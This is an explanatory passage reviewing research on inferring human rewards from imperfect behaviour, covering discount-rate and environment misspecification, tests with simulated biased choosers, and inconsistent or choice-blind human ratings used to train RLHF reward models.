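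Now suppose three people have these three rewards and discount at 0.9, while the learner assumes 0.91. The three behave identically, so the learner has to treat them identically. But at 0.91, the person with rewards of 89 for making dough and −98 for baking should buy bread, while the other two should bake. Judging everyone at 0.9 doesn't solve the problem, because the learner may already have inferred a reward such as −90.2 for making dough and 100 for baking. Under that reward, making dough and then baking is worth 0.8 at 0.91, which fits the behaviour, but −0.2 at 0.9.

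Skalse and Abate proved in 2023 that a wrong discount rate can lead to the wrong best policy, but they supposed that a nearly correct rate would give a nearly correct result. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they proved that this is not guaranteed. The paper measures the distance between reward functions with STARC, which ignores shaping and overall scale. Two reward functions rank all policies the same way at a distance of 0, rank them in opposite orders at 1, and are unrelated at about 0.5. A small distance limits how much a machine can lose by pursuing one reward instead of the other, as a share of the difference between the best policy and the worst.

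A learner that assumes one discount rate provably cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5 when the person uses a different rate, however close the two are. The result holds for perfect optimality, Boltzmann rationality and every other choice model in which shaping does not change behaviour. The only condition on the environment is that actions make some difference to what happens next.

### Errors about the surroundings

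The same is true of errors about how the environment works, though here reward moves between the possible outcomes of one action. Skalse and Abate describe someone on a slippery grid, where a step to the right is equally likely to go straight right, up and right, or down and right. One reward function gives 1 for each of these movements. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal, which also averages 1. If both functions use the opposite signs for movements to the left, and give 0 for moving straight up or down, the person will behave the same way under either.

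On a dry grid, where every step goes straight, the first function favours walking right and the second favours walking left. A learner that watches a person on the slippery floor but wrongly believes the floor is dry cannot tell which of these opposite aims the person has.

The smaller a mistake about the environment is, the larger the rewards must be for it to cause the same damage. Suppose an action's two outcomes are wrongly assumed to be equally likely. Under that assumption, rewards of 1 and 1 have the same average as rewards of −99 and 101. If the first outcome's true probability is 51%, the averages are 1 and −1.

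Skalse and Abate also consider small errors in the observed behaviour, such as those from a finite record. Someone who picks tea over coffee 50.1% of the time seems to prefer tea, but a change to 49.9% reverses the inference. This need not be alarming when a person so close to indifference has little to lose, but the problem remains even if the learner considers only reward functions of a fixed size, because large rewards can also nearly cancel each other out. For example, rewards of 90 for making dough and −100 for baking leave a person who discounts at 0.9 exactly indifferent between home baking and the shop.

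### The right model and unlimited data

A learner with the correct choice model and discount rate still can't distinguish a reward from its shaped versions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that under Boltzmann rationality this ambiguity is harmless if the machine acts in the same environment as the person and discounts at the same rate. All the rewards that fit the behaviour then rank the policies in the same order.

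The guarantee no longer holds if the machine uses a different discount rate or acts in a different environment. For any observed behaviour, some of the rewards that fit it can then be as far apart as the STARC measure allows. For example, a robot that learned from someone on the slippery grid could walk in the wrong direction once the floor had dried.

Hyperbolic discounting makes this problem hard to avoid. A machine must discount exponentially to plan consistently, so a developer who wants consistent plans has to give it a different discount function from the person's. In the paper with the gym example, Skalse and Abate prove that the person's behaviour may then not be enough to determine the best plan, even if the learner has unlimited data and knows exactly how the person discounts and chooses.

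A hyperbolic discounter may count a reward one step away at half its value. If making dough has a reward of −1 and baking has a reward of 3, home baking seems worth −1 + 3/2 = 0.5 to this person. Rewards of 4 and −7 also give 4 − 7/2 = 0.5. With β = 1, the person chooses home baking 62% of the time in either case. But a machine that plans for them with γ = 0.9 will value home baking at 1.7 under the first pair of rewards and −2.3 under the second. It should bake for a person with the first pair and go to the shop for a person with the second, but it cannot tell the two people apart.

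These rewards are ordinary in size. The person gives the next step a weight of 0.5 and the machine gives it 0.9, so a little shaping reverses the decision. With weights of 0.9 and 0.91, reversing it took rewards of nearly 100.

The theorem covers the naive, sophisticated and resolute choosers in the gym example. In the bread example all three behave alike, because there is only one decision to make. For any true reward, another reward produces the same behaviour but has different best policies under exponential discounting. This holds in any task that is sure to end and where the person has some influence over which states they reach, unless the machine gives the next step exactly the same relative weight as the person does. Skalse and Abate prove that even then the problem arises in some environments if the two discount functions differ at later steps.

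### Why the theorems disagree

Hong and colleagues prove that a small error in the discount rate has a limited effect, while Skalse and Abate prove that its effect can be almost as bad as possible. The bread example shows how both can be true. Suppose the learner knows that making dough has a reward of −1 and has to infer only the reward for baking, which is really 2. The person discounts at 0.9 and the learner assumes 0.91. To match a total value of 0.8, the learner infers that baking has a reward of 1.8/0.91, or about 1.98, which is very close to the true reward. If the learner knows neither reward, the same error in the discount rate allows every row of the table.

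Hong and colleagues exclude the second case by assuming that only one θ best fits the person's behaviour. They call this a strong assumption, and make it to study misspecification separately from ambiguity. Skalse and Abate object that most real problems violate the assumption, and that Hong and colleagues leave log-concavity largely unexamined. Hong and colleagues do acknowledge that log-concavity can fail, but they use experiments to argue that many common biases satisfy it.

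The two groups also measure errors in the reward differently, one by squared distance in θ and the other by STARC. Multiplying every reward by ten moves θ a long way without changing which policies are better. Conversely, a person who likes tea 0.01 points more than coffee is only 0.02 points away from one who likes it 0.01 points less, though they rank the drinks in opposite orders. That difference is tiny in squared distance but as large as possible under STARC. Ranking is usually the better test for deciding what a machine should do, but because STARC measures losses relative to what is at stake, it can make a mistake look serious when the mistake has almost no effect.

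Statisticians have found a similar contrast. Hong and colleagues cite a 2015 result by Houman Owhadi and others that two very similar models can lead to opposite Bayesian conclusions, and a 2020 result by Björn Sprungk that inference is stable under a different measure of the distance between models.

There is less disagreement about new environments than the theorems suggest. Hong and colleagues compared parameters rather than the performance of a machine that uses them, because some environments can magnify even a small difference between two rewards. They write that one cannot bound the loss without knowing where the machine will act. Their encouraging theorem therefore does not guarantee that a nearly correct reward is safe to pursue in a new environment.

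Skalse and Abate's theorems describe the worst case, so a single pair of strange rewards can be enough to defeat a guarantee. Few people, for example, would value making dough at 89 points and baking it at minus 98. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out implausible rewards might restore some guarantees. If a developer could name a set of rewards that contained the true one with 95% probability, and the choice model were robust within that set, the learner would come close to the true reward with at least 95% probability. At the extreme, if only one step can carry reward, a wrong discount rate no longer changes which policy is best, but few human aims are that simple.

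The person with rewards of 89 and −98 and the person with rewards of −1 and 2 have identical records of choices, so the developer would have to choose the set based on something other than those records.

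## Tests on choosers whose real objective is known

Worst-case theorems don't show how large the error usually is. Measuring it requires knowing the chooser's real objective, so most researchers program the chooser themselves. They write a reward function and a planner that pursues it with some bias, then record what the planner does. A learner infers a reward from this record alone, and the researchers compare it with the one they wrote.

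### The donut store and the vegetarian cafe

In an early study from 2016, Evans and colleagues tried to infer a person's wants and biases together. Their small grid had two branches of a donut store, a vegetarian cafe and a noodle shop. Each place gives some reward on arrival and more one step later. Alice and Beth, who walk the grid, discount hyperbolically, so a donut can be tempting up close even if the cafe gives more reward in total. Alice is naive, meaning she doesn't foresee this temptation. She takes the shortest route to the cafe, which passes a donut store, and goes into the store. Beth has similar tastes but is sophisticated, so she foresees the temptation and takes a longer route that avoids the store.

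The learner has to infer the kind of walker from the recorded path. It uses Bayes' rule to compute the probability of each combination of what each restaurant is worth to the walker, which places the walker believes are open, how steeply they discount, whether they foresee their own lapses, and how random their choices are. Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result doesn't prevent this inference, because the learner includes only planners that pursue what the walker wants, even if imperfectly.

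The learner infers from Alice's path that she is either naive or very erratic. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than donuts, because she set out for it, but not much more, because she didn't walk past the donut store. If the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know it, another possible explanation for her path is that she was heading for noodles and settled for the cafe.

In another example, the same walker makes three trips and ends up at the donut store on two of them. A learner that rules out time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the trip to the cafe as noise. The full model gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the cafe. On the cafe trip, the walker took Beth's long route, which is hard to explain unless they were avoiding temptation. The probability depends on the prior, and it rises if the prior gives less weight to very erratic walkers.

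Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with human judgement. In their first experiment, 120 people saw two earlier trips that suggested a liking for the cafe, then rated four explanations of either Alice's path or Beth's. They rated giving in to temptation highest for Alice and avoiding it highest for Beth. In the second experiment, 31 people explained Alice's path and 40 explained Beth's, all in their own words and without seeing any earlier trips. The same three kinds of explanation ranked highest among both people's explanations and the model's, with false beliefs and simple preferences ahead of temptation.

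In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three trips, and 27 of them (54%) thought that the walker preferred the cafe. That majority is too small to show what most people would think. Even a clear majority would show only that the model's conclusions match people's. If people tend to see temptation where there is none, a learner that matches them will make the same mistake. Evans and colleagues list finding a better standard than human judgement as a priority.

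### Biases written into the planning equation

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, scored their learners against rewards that they had set. They started from the Bellman equation, which describes a perfect planner:

V(s) = max over a of the sum over s′ of P(s′ | s, a) · [r(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)].

Here V(s) is the value of being in state s, and P is the probability that action a leads to state s′. Changing one part of the equation at a time produces different kinds of biased chooser:

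| Part of the equation | Change | Resulting chooser |
|---|---|---|
| max | Soften it with the Boltzmann rule | Sometimes picks worse actions |
| P | Exaggerate or flatten the differences between probabilities | Over- or underestimates their control over events |
| P | Inflate the probability of good or bad outcomes | Is optimistic or pessimistic |
| r | Compress large rewards and magnify losses | Is averse to losses |
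| The sum of r and γV | Replace it with a maximum | Cares about the best moment, not the total |
| γ | Lower it, make it hyperbolic, or stop after a few steps | Is short-sighted |

Chan and colleagues tested each bias at many strengths in 20 small random worlds, each with 64 possible reward functions. They scored the learner by log loss, which is −ln of the probability it gave to the true reward function, so lower is better. When the learner knew the exact bias and saw 30 steps of behaviour, every bias except loss aversion had some strength at which the learner's loss was lower than with a perfectly rational chooser.

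This happens because a perfect planner often behaves the same way under different objectives. On one grid, a rational walker always goes around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a nearer reward is worth 1 or nothing. A walker who looks only five steps ahead takes the nearer reward if it is worth 1, so their path reveals its value. Random mistakes can also help reveal an objective. Someone who never errs picks A over B whether A is better by 0.1 points or by 3. A chooser with β = 1 picks A 52% of the time in the first case and 95% in the second, so enough choices will reveal the gap.

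In a driving simulation with four possible objectives, the learner's log loss in inferring the driver's objective was 0.69 when the driver planned 3 steps ahead, 0.82 for 5 steps and 1.38 for 7 steps. These losses correspond to giving the true objective a probability of about 50%, 44% and 25%. A learner that had seen no driving would also give it 25%. With every objective, the driver who planned 7 steps ahead merged between two other cars. The more short-sighted drivers went off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed.

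None of this helps a learner that assumes the wrong bias. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with a learner that always assumed Boltzmann rationality, and found that it could do worse than one that ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. With 64 equally likely reward functions, keeping the prior gives a log loss of 4.2, while a learner that favours a wrong one so strongly that it gives the true one a probability of 0.001 has a log loss of 6.9.

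One of their grids shows how this can happen. A small reward lies near the walker at the bottom, and a larger one lies further away at the top. A walker who plans at most four steps ahead doesn't consider the top reward and goes down. The Boltzmann learner assumes that the walker weighed both rewards, and infers that the bottom one can't be much smaller than the top one.

If the learner assumed the right kind of bias at the wrong strength, it often still beat the Boltzmann learner. It also did so when it mistook a walker who plans a fixed number of steps ahead for one who discounts too steeply, or the reverse. This helps a developer who knows that users are short-sighted but not how short-sighted. It helps less with the smoker, where the developer doesn't know whether there is a bias at all.

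*The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level* (2022) suggests an easier precaution, which is to keep the Boltzmann model but estimate β from human data for each type of feedback. In its simulations and user study, overestimating people's rationality did serious damage, and fitting β helped even when the choosers had systematic biases. To see a likely reason, suppose someone prefers either A or B by 1 point. If they pick B once, the odds that they prefer B rise by a factor of exp(β), which is 148 for β = 5 but only 2.7 for β = 1. If the choice was a mistake, a lower β limits the damage, though the odds still move the wrong way.

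### Learning the bias from data

A developer who doesn't know the bias could try to learn it. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to model the person's planner. The network takes a map and a reward function and returns a policy. Once the network imitates the person well, the learner can hold it fixed and adjust the reward function until the network's policy matches what the person did on a new map.

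To infer a person's reward, they had to add assumptions. They first assumed that a person plans in the same way on similar maps. This does not rule out the reversed explanation, in which the person plans as badly as possible for the opposite reward, so they tried two ways of ruling it out. One learner was given the reward on 7,000 maps and had to infer it on 1,000 more. Another was never given a reward, but started with a network that imitated a perfect planner and adjusted it, on the assumption that people are close to optimal.

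The tests used 14-by-14 grids with seven rewarding or punishing squares. There were six kinds of simulated chooser: optimal, naive, sophisticated, short-sighted, overconfident and underconfident. Each came in a version with Boltzmann noise and a version without. Shah and colleagues planned perfectly for each inferred reward and measured how much of the greatest possible true reward this earned:

| What the learner assumed or was given | Average over the 12 choosers |
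|---|---|
| Chooser is optimal | 67.0% |
| Chooser is Boltzmann-rational | 79.7% |
| True rewards on 7,000 maps | 89.5% |
| No true rewards, near-optimal starting point | 86.4% |
| No true rewards, no near-optimal starting point | 2.6% |

The learner in the bottom row recovered almost nothing of the chooser's reward function. But after the researchers moved the walls, it correctly predicted 72% of the optimal chooser's moves, compared with 64% for the learner in the row above, so a developer who checked only predictions would have picked the worst reward function in the table.

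Learning the bias also had a drawback, because the network planned imprecisely. When the chooser was optimal, an exact planner recovered 98.1% of the possible reward, while the two learned planners recovered about 87% and 86%. Shah and colleagues concluded that this loss outweighed the benefit of learning the bias.

The exact planner recovered 96% or more from the naive and sophisticated choosers without modelling their biases, but only 9% from an otherwise optimal chooser with Boltzmann noise. Shah and colleagues suspect that assuming optimality works on these maps as long as the chooser eventually reaches the best square. If so, ignoring systematic bias does unusually little harm on these maps. A smoker who keeps giving in, for example, never reaches the equivalent of the best square.

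More recently, *Supervised Reward Inference* dropped the learned planner and trained a network on 5,000 examples with known rewards to predict reward directly from behaviour. On the 2019 grids, the network came close to the maximum for every kind of chooser.

The learner also worked when the demonstrated behaviour was wrong from start to finish. In one test, a simulated robot arm circled the mirror image of its goal. From ten such demonstrations, the learner inferred a reward that brought the arm, on average over time, 93% of the way to the real goal, compared with 96% for the true reward. Standard imitation methods left the arm further from the goal than it had started.

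The network could undo the mirroring because its training examples paired mirrored movements with the real goals. For the same reason, it would send the arm to the wrong place if someone then demonstrated the task correctly. The method's guarantee covers only people who behave the same way in training and in use.

### Options the person never considered

A learner can have a correct model of how someone compares options and still be wrong about which options they compared. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy packaging caught their eye, and who never noticed a cheaper pack with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

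Freedman and colleagues tested such errors on four grids with patches of lava. A simulated person picked the best path from one set of paths, and the robot assumed that the person had picked it from another. Regret was the reward that the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real set. The median regret was zero in every class of error, so a wrong set often made no difference to what the robot did.

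If the best path was in both sets, assuming too few options led to an average regret of 0.04, and assuming too many led to −0.04, a gain. The values are exact opposites because the person picks the same path either way, so swapping the sets only reverses the sign of the regret.

The errors led to more regret when the best path was one the person didn't have. Average regret was 0.23 if the robot's set also contained every path the person could choose, and 2.06 if it left some of them out. One run, with a regret of 24.7, accounts for about half of the total regret in the second group. In cases like this, the person can choose only between two long walks through lava, and takes the one with slightly less lava. The robot's set contains that walk but not the worse one, and every other path in it is shorter and has less lava, so the robot concludes that the person wants to walk as far as possible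 through as much lava as possible.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that developers err towards assuming too many options, which makes this kind of reversal less likely. That would not have helped the shopper, whose robot had already assumed too many. They also tested a more natural mistake. The person considered only paths that end at the goal, as the word "goal" suggests, but the robot assumed that they had also considered a path that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere. The robot's regret was 0.67. A smoker who has never heard of nicotine patches poses the same problem, because their cigarette purchases don't show that they turned the patches down.

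### Provoking a bias and discounting it

Two studies from 2026 use known objectives to test ways of handling biased choices. In *From Observation to Intervention*, simulated users repeatedly choose among options that succeed or fail, and learn from what they think happened. If an option succeeds 80% of the time but a user overlooks half of the successes, that user will treat it exactly as an accurate user would treat an option that succeeds 40% of the time. Classifiers given 10,000 records of choices from each kind of user identified the kind of user correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance.

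Interference can expose a different bias, in which users who expect success tend to see failures as successes. When the researchers made an option fail repeatedly, biased users kept choosing it after accurate users had given up. After 16 rounds, a user's next choice was enough to tell which group they belonged to about 95% of the time, assuming the two groups were equally common. Reaching that accuracy took 27 rounds when users could leave the option at any time.

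The test doesn't work on users who only overlook successes, because they see a forced failure just as accurate users do. *From Observation to Intervention* also warns that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and that people may stick with an option out of habit or because their goals have changed. It recommends banning fabricated outcomes outright.

Horter and colleagues used comparisons between answers, as in RLHF, pairing the known correct answer to each question with one that a common bias would favour. In a classic example of such a bias, people hear about Linda, a former student activist, and judge that she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible. The researchers labelled the data so that the biased answer won three times out of four. A second language model estimated how likely each label was to reflect a bias, and training used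 a lower β for the labels it rated more likely to do so. The researchers report that the resulting model picked the unbiased answer more often than one trained without the adjustment, and did no worse on unrelated tasks.

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, three biased labels outweigh one correct label unless β for the biased labels is less than a third of β for the correct one. Lowering β equally for every label would still favor the biased answer, so the method works only if the second model can tell the labels apart. Horter and colleagues used examples with known answers to calibrate that model and to decide how sharply to lower β. Such examples are available for statistics questions but not for choices like a smoker's, which have no answer key.

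### From simulated choosers to real people

Hong and colleagues measured how the error in the inferred reward shrinks as the assumed choice model improves. In their grids, reaching a goal is worth 3 points, stopping at a waypoint is worth 1, and 30% of moves go astray. Some simulated walkers underestimated how often moves go astray and took dangerous routes to the goal. Others discounted future rewards too steeply and stopped at the waypoint. The learner inferred the goal's value on the assumption that the walker had neither bias. Its error was small whenever the walker's behavior was close to that of an unbiased walker, which is consistent with the more reassuring of their two theorems.

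The same pattern appeared in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The learner had to infer the pad's position from how simulated pilots flew. The pilots either misjudged how strongly the engines push sideways or had not finished learning to fly.

Ten people then played the game. They tended to underestimate gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a single network to imitate all ten and treated it as the true human policy. They gave the learner a series of choice models ranging from a near-perfect pilot to this network. The closer the model was to the network, the smaller the error in the inferred position of the pad, and no small difference between the two caused a large error.

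This is encouraging, but each model in the series was closer to the correct one than the last, and a researcher who has to guess at people's biases can't count on that. The learner also had to find only one number in each test, so the tests excluded the trade-offs between several rewards that make a tiny error in the discount rate so damaging in Skalse and Abate's proofs.

Chan and colleagues explain why so much of this work uses simulated people. In a simulation, researchers can change one bias and hold everything else fixed, so they know what caused an error and can measure its size. They can't assign biases to real people, who have several at once, including some that nobody has described. They also can't observe what real people want. They could ask, but the answers may be biased too, and correcting them would require the theory of bias that the experiment was meant to test.

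Researchers know the objective in Lunar Lander because the game sets it, which isn't true of a real smoker. A researcher can program one simulated smoker who wants to quit and another who wants to smoke, and measure how far a learner goes wrong with each, but can't tell from the results which program is more like the real person.

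## Inconsistent ratings in the training of language models

Nobody knows the true objectives of the people whose judgements train reward models, so nobody can check a reward model against those objectives. Researchers can at least check whether a rater is consistent by asking the same question twice, but they seldom do. In the most widely used RLHF datasets, a rater rarely sees the same answer again.

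*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test of whether people repeat their ratings. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and rated one answer as much better, slightly better, or about the same as the other. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 cases, or 68%. The rate was 74% when they had first called an answer much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the difference could be due to chance, but the researchers considered the slight preferences too unstable and tested their models only on the strong ones.

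A rater with a stable preference can have an agreement rate of only 68%. Someone who picks one answer 80% of the time, independently on each occasion, will agree with themselves on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of repeats. The Bradley–Terry model can represent this person accurately, with a score gap of ln 4, or about 1.4 points, between the answers. The model has problems only if the changes tend to go in one direction or depend on something that nobody recorded, and a simple retest can't show whether they do.

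### Two scores for the same thing

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) used software to search two public datasets for pairs of similar requests that the same person had happened to rate. In PRISM, people score chatbots' answers on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 people score how harmful various requests to a chatbot are. The researchers called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by at least 15 points. They found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms.

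Some of the differences are large. A chatbot answered "Hello" with "Hi there! How can I help you today?", and one rater scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another rater gave 89 and then 15 to the same accurate explanation of whether one can bury a geocache.

The totals exaggerate the problem. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical answers. In the other 71, the rater was scoring two different answers to nearly the same request and may have liked one better. The PluriHarms total has a similar flaw. All 673 cases come from seven pairs of requests, and in four of those pairs the researchers judged one request more harmful than the other, so a careful rater should score them differently. By the definitions in the paper's appendix, in about 106 of the 240 cases counted as inconsistent, the ratings differ by more than 15 points in the direction the researchers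 thought correct.

The remaining three pairs give cleaner evidence because the researchers judged that each pair made the same request in different words. Scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of these cases and by more than 30 points in 17%.

| What both versions asked about | Average harm score, first wording | Average harm score, second wording | Raters who differed by more than 30 points |
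|---|---|---|---|
| The education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 | 6.2 | 5% |
| Analysing an app for security flaws | 48.2 | 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 | 64.7 | 24% |

More than a fifth of raters gave the two versions of the app request substantially different scores, but the increases and decreases roughly cancelled out, so the average hardly moved. A similar share did so for the reactor, but there the average fell by 15 points. Hiring more raters would settle the app's score, but for the reactor it would only give a more precise estimate of the wording's effect. Some raters may have seen a real difference between the reactor requests, since only one researcher decided which pairs were equivalent. But it is hard to explain that way why one person scored the two versions 100 and 0.

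The 15-point threshold is also a choice. Ghafouri and colleagues picked it because it is roughly one standard deviation of the score differences. In a pool that includes looser matches, 54% of PRISM pairs and 37% of PluriHarms pairs exceed it. If a difference has to be twice the rater's own standard deviation to count, the shares drop to 21% and 15%.

### Four kinds of response

Survey researchers have long known that people answer questions on which they have no opinion. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many Americans' answers to the same political question, asked at different times, were barely related. Ghafouri and colleagues call such an answer a non-attitude. They distinguish it from a constructed preference, which a person puts together on the spot from whatever stands out. The standard evidence for constructed preferences is laboratory findings of framing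 effects and preference reversals.

| Response | What the rater does | How a developer could detect it | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Has no opinion and answers because somebody asked | Repeat the item later and see whether the score jumps about for no plausible reason | Drop it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot | Reword the item and see whether the score changes | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
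| Measurement artefact | Misunderstands the task or doesn't read the answer | Look for high scores on obvious failures, or choices that change when the answers swap places | Repair the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | Reports a real view, though perhaps a loosely held one | Check that it survives repetition and rewording, and fits the person's other views and actions | Train on it |

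To try this out, the researchers took the 44 PRISM cases in which a rater gave the same answer from the same chatbot clearly different scores. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, including the greeting. Another 14 were constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model. The rater may have found the reply balanced on one day and evasive on the other. Four were artefacts. In one of these, the chatbot had only repeated the user's question, and the rater gave it scores of 1 and 47. The last was a political remark, on which the researchers thought the rater might have real but unsettled views.

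The scores alone can't support this sorting, because every case consists of one answer and two scores. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the cases largely by asking themselves whether anyone could plausibly have a view about the content. Unsurprisingly, all 18 greetings and pleasantries ended up as non-attitudes. They acknowledge that a non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical behaviour. They also selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the percentages don't show how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general.

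A non-attitude about a number may also be less serious than it looks. The person who rated the greeting may have thought it was perfectly fine all three times but had no idea what score such a greeting deserves. If so, they would still have preferred it to a rude one every time, and a reward model trained on comparisons would have learned that preference correctly.

Consistency checks can miss problems too. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative", when the developer meant something closer to "supportive", will pass every test in the table. To find such raters, a developer has to compare how different groups use the scale or interview raters about what they thought the question meant.

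### Removing the less consistent raters

Ghafouri and colleagues also found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters scored requests as 13 points less harmful on average. They then simulated panels of five raters who decided by majority vote whether a request was harmful. Leaving out the less consistent raters reversed the verdict on 18.6% of requests. If this holds in commercial datasets, a developer who treats all raters alike trains a more permissive chatbot than one who filters out the less consistent raters.

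Whether the filtered verdicts are better depends on what "less consistent" means. The researchers grouped the requests into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and compared the variance of each person's scores within a theme with the variance of random selections of that person's scores. They counted people as inconsistent if their scores varied a lot within themes, not if they gave different scores to a repeated item.

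Suppose one rater scores three requests about self-harm, ordered from mild to extreme, at 90, 95 and 100, and another scores them at 20, 60 and 95. If the two use the scale similarly elsewhere, the second counts as less consistent and is also more lenient on average. But the second rater may be better at telling mild requests from extreme ones. So although the 13-point gap is good evidence that the filter would make a chatbot stricter, it is poor evidence that people want that. The researchers did not train a reward model on the filtered ratings, and they describe the effect on its performance as an open question.

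### Choices swapped behind the rater's back

In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and colleagues tested whether people know what they have just chosen. They asked participants which of two faces was more attractive, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked them to explain their choice. Participants objected only 13% of the time. Johansson's group called this failure to notice the switch "choice blindness."

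Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the trick to RLHF. Fifty online raters each compared 20 pairs of chatbot answers. For four of the pairs, Wu then presented the rejected answer as the rater's choice and asked why it was better. Raters pointed out only 9% of the 200 swaps. One rater had chosen an explanation of how the planet Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. When shown the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, the rater praised it for giving "specific and accurate information".

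Most raters were not fooled this thoroughly. Wu used language models to work out which answer each rater's reason fitted, and checked the first round of results by hand. Only 21% of the reasons fitted the swapped answer. Another 34.5% fitted the answer the rater had chosen, even though the rater hadn't complained, and 35.5% were too vague to match to either answer ("Good response. I like it"). The rest were the objections.

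Some people may notice a swap and not mention it. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured people's pupils, which widen with surprise, as they looked at swapped pictures. Their pupils widened on swapped trials whether or not they said anything. When asked afterwards, participants also identified swaps they hadn't reported at the time. Wu replies that this makes no difference to RLHF, because an annotation platform records only labels, and a rater who notices a swap but doesn't object leaves the same wrong label as one who doesn't notice.

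That reply would be right if a platform swapped people's choices and then asked them to confirm the result. In ordinary annotation, the platform records the rater's choice at the click, without swapping it. The 91% figure therefore doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong. It doesn't even show that the raters would choose differently if asked again, which Wu did not test and lists as future work.

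In *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) asked 32 participants to choose between pairs of faces, then sometimes presented the rejected face as the one they had chosen. Participants objected to only 17% of these swaps. Afterwards they rated every face separately, and 25 of them did so again about two weeks later. In the first ratings, these 25 people still rated the face they had originally chosen higher in swapped pairs, by 0.38 standard deviations, compared with 0.68 in pairs where they had not had to explain their choice. Two weeks later, the gaps were 0.55 and 0.54. The swaps had weakened people's preferences temporarily but had not reversed them on average.

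### Reversing labels on purpose

Wu also examined how unstable labels would affect a reward model. Wu reversed a random share of the labels in 160,800 comparisons that Anthropic had published, trained two small reward models on the result, and tested them on comparisons with intact labels. The reward margin is the average amount by which a model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one. The smaller model's margin fell by half when about 16% of the training labels were reversed, and the larger model's when about 33% were. The smaller model's accuracy, the share of comparisons in which it scored the chosen answer higher, dropped by only 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels reversed and by 4.5 points with 30% reversed.

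The Bradley–Terry formula predicts this pattern. Suppose raters pick answer A over answer B 88% of the time, which corresponds to a gap of 2 points. If someone reverses a share f of the labels at random, A's recorded share becomes

(1 − f) × 88% + f × 12%.

With 16% of labels reversed, answer A still wins 76% of the time, but the gap falls to about 1.1. With 30% reversed, A wins 65% of the time and the gap is 0.6. Accuracy depends only on which answer is ahead, and A stays ahead until half the labels are reversed. A developer who watches accuracy will therefore see little change as the model becomes less confident in its learned preferences.

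To see whether this matters, Wu used the reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, and scored the picks with a model trained on the intact labels. The benefit of picking shrank as more labels were wrong and disappeared at 50%, where the labels contain no information. The reward models trained on wrong labels still scored their own picks higher as the number of answers grew. Wu didn't train a chatbot with these reward models.

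Reversals did more harm when they were concentrated on close comparisons. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons with the smallest margins, the smaller model changed its preference in 40% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% with the largest margins changed 23%. Real raters probably waver most on close comparisons, as they seemed to in the three-day retest. But a rater who can't decide between two answers will reverse about half of such comparisons, whereas Wu reversed all of them, so the experiment probably overstates the harm from ordinary indecision.

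### Changing one's mind about a kidney

The evidence so far does little to explain why people change their answers. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2026) investigated this with moral choices in *Moral Change or Noise?*. Participants decided which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney, given eight facts about each, such as years on the waiting list, child dependants and any violent crimes. Each session had 60 of these choices. Six scenarios came up twice in every session, with the layout shuffled so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who completed at least three sessions and passed all the attention checks.

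On average, participants departed from their usual answer between 6% and 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven facts favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would depart from their more frequent answer about 34% of the time over six showings. A person who departs from their usual answer 20% of the time will contradict themselves on 32% of repeats, so the 20% is closer to the chatbot retest figure than it looks.

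Keswani and colleagues then fitted a separate model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave each fact. Nearly half the participants gradually relied on fewer facts. Fifty-five kept weighing many facts in much the same way but still gave unsteady answers. Another 153 were unsteady and also shifted their weights considerably between sessions. A Bradley–Terry model trained on a person's own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this last group than for the steadiest one, and its predictions for the last group usually got worse over time.

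People who come to rely on fewer facts may be tired, in which case their early choices are the better guide for a developer, or they may have worked out what matters to them, in which case the later choices are. Someone whose weights keep shifting may be undecided, or may believe that each case deserves a fresh look. Keswani and colleagues call some changes legitimate, such as those from reflection, and others arbitrary, such as those from fatigue. They conclude that choices alone can't reliably separate the two, and recommend asking people for their reasons. The swapped answers suggest some caution about that, since a fifth of the reasons there defended an answer the rater had rejected.

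### Whether the errors average out

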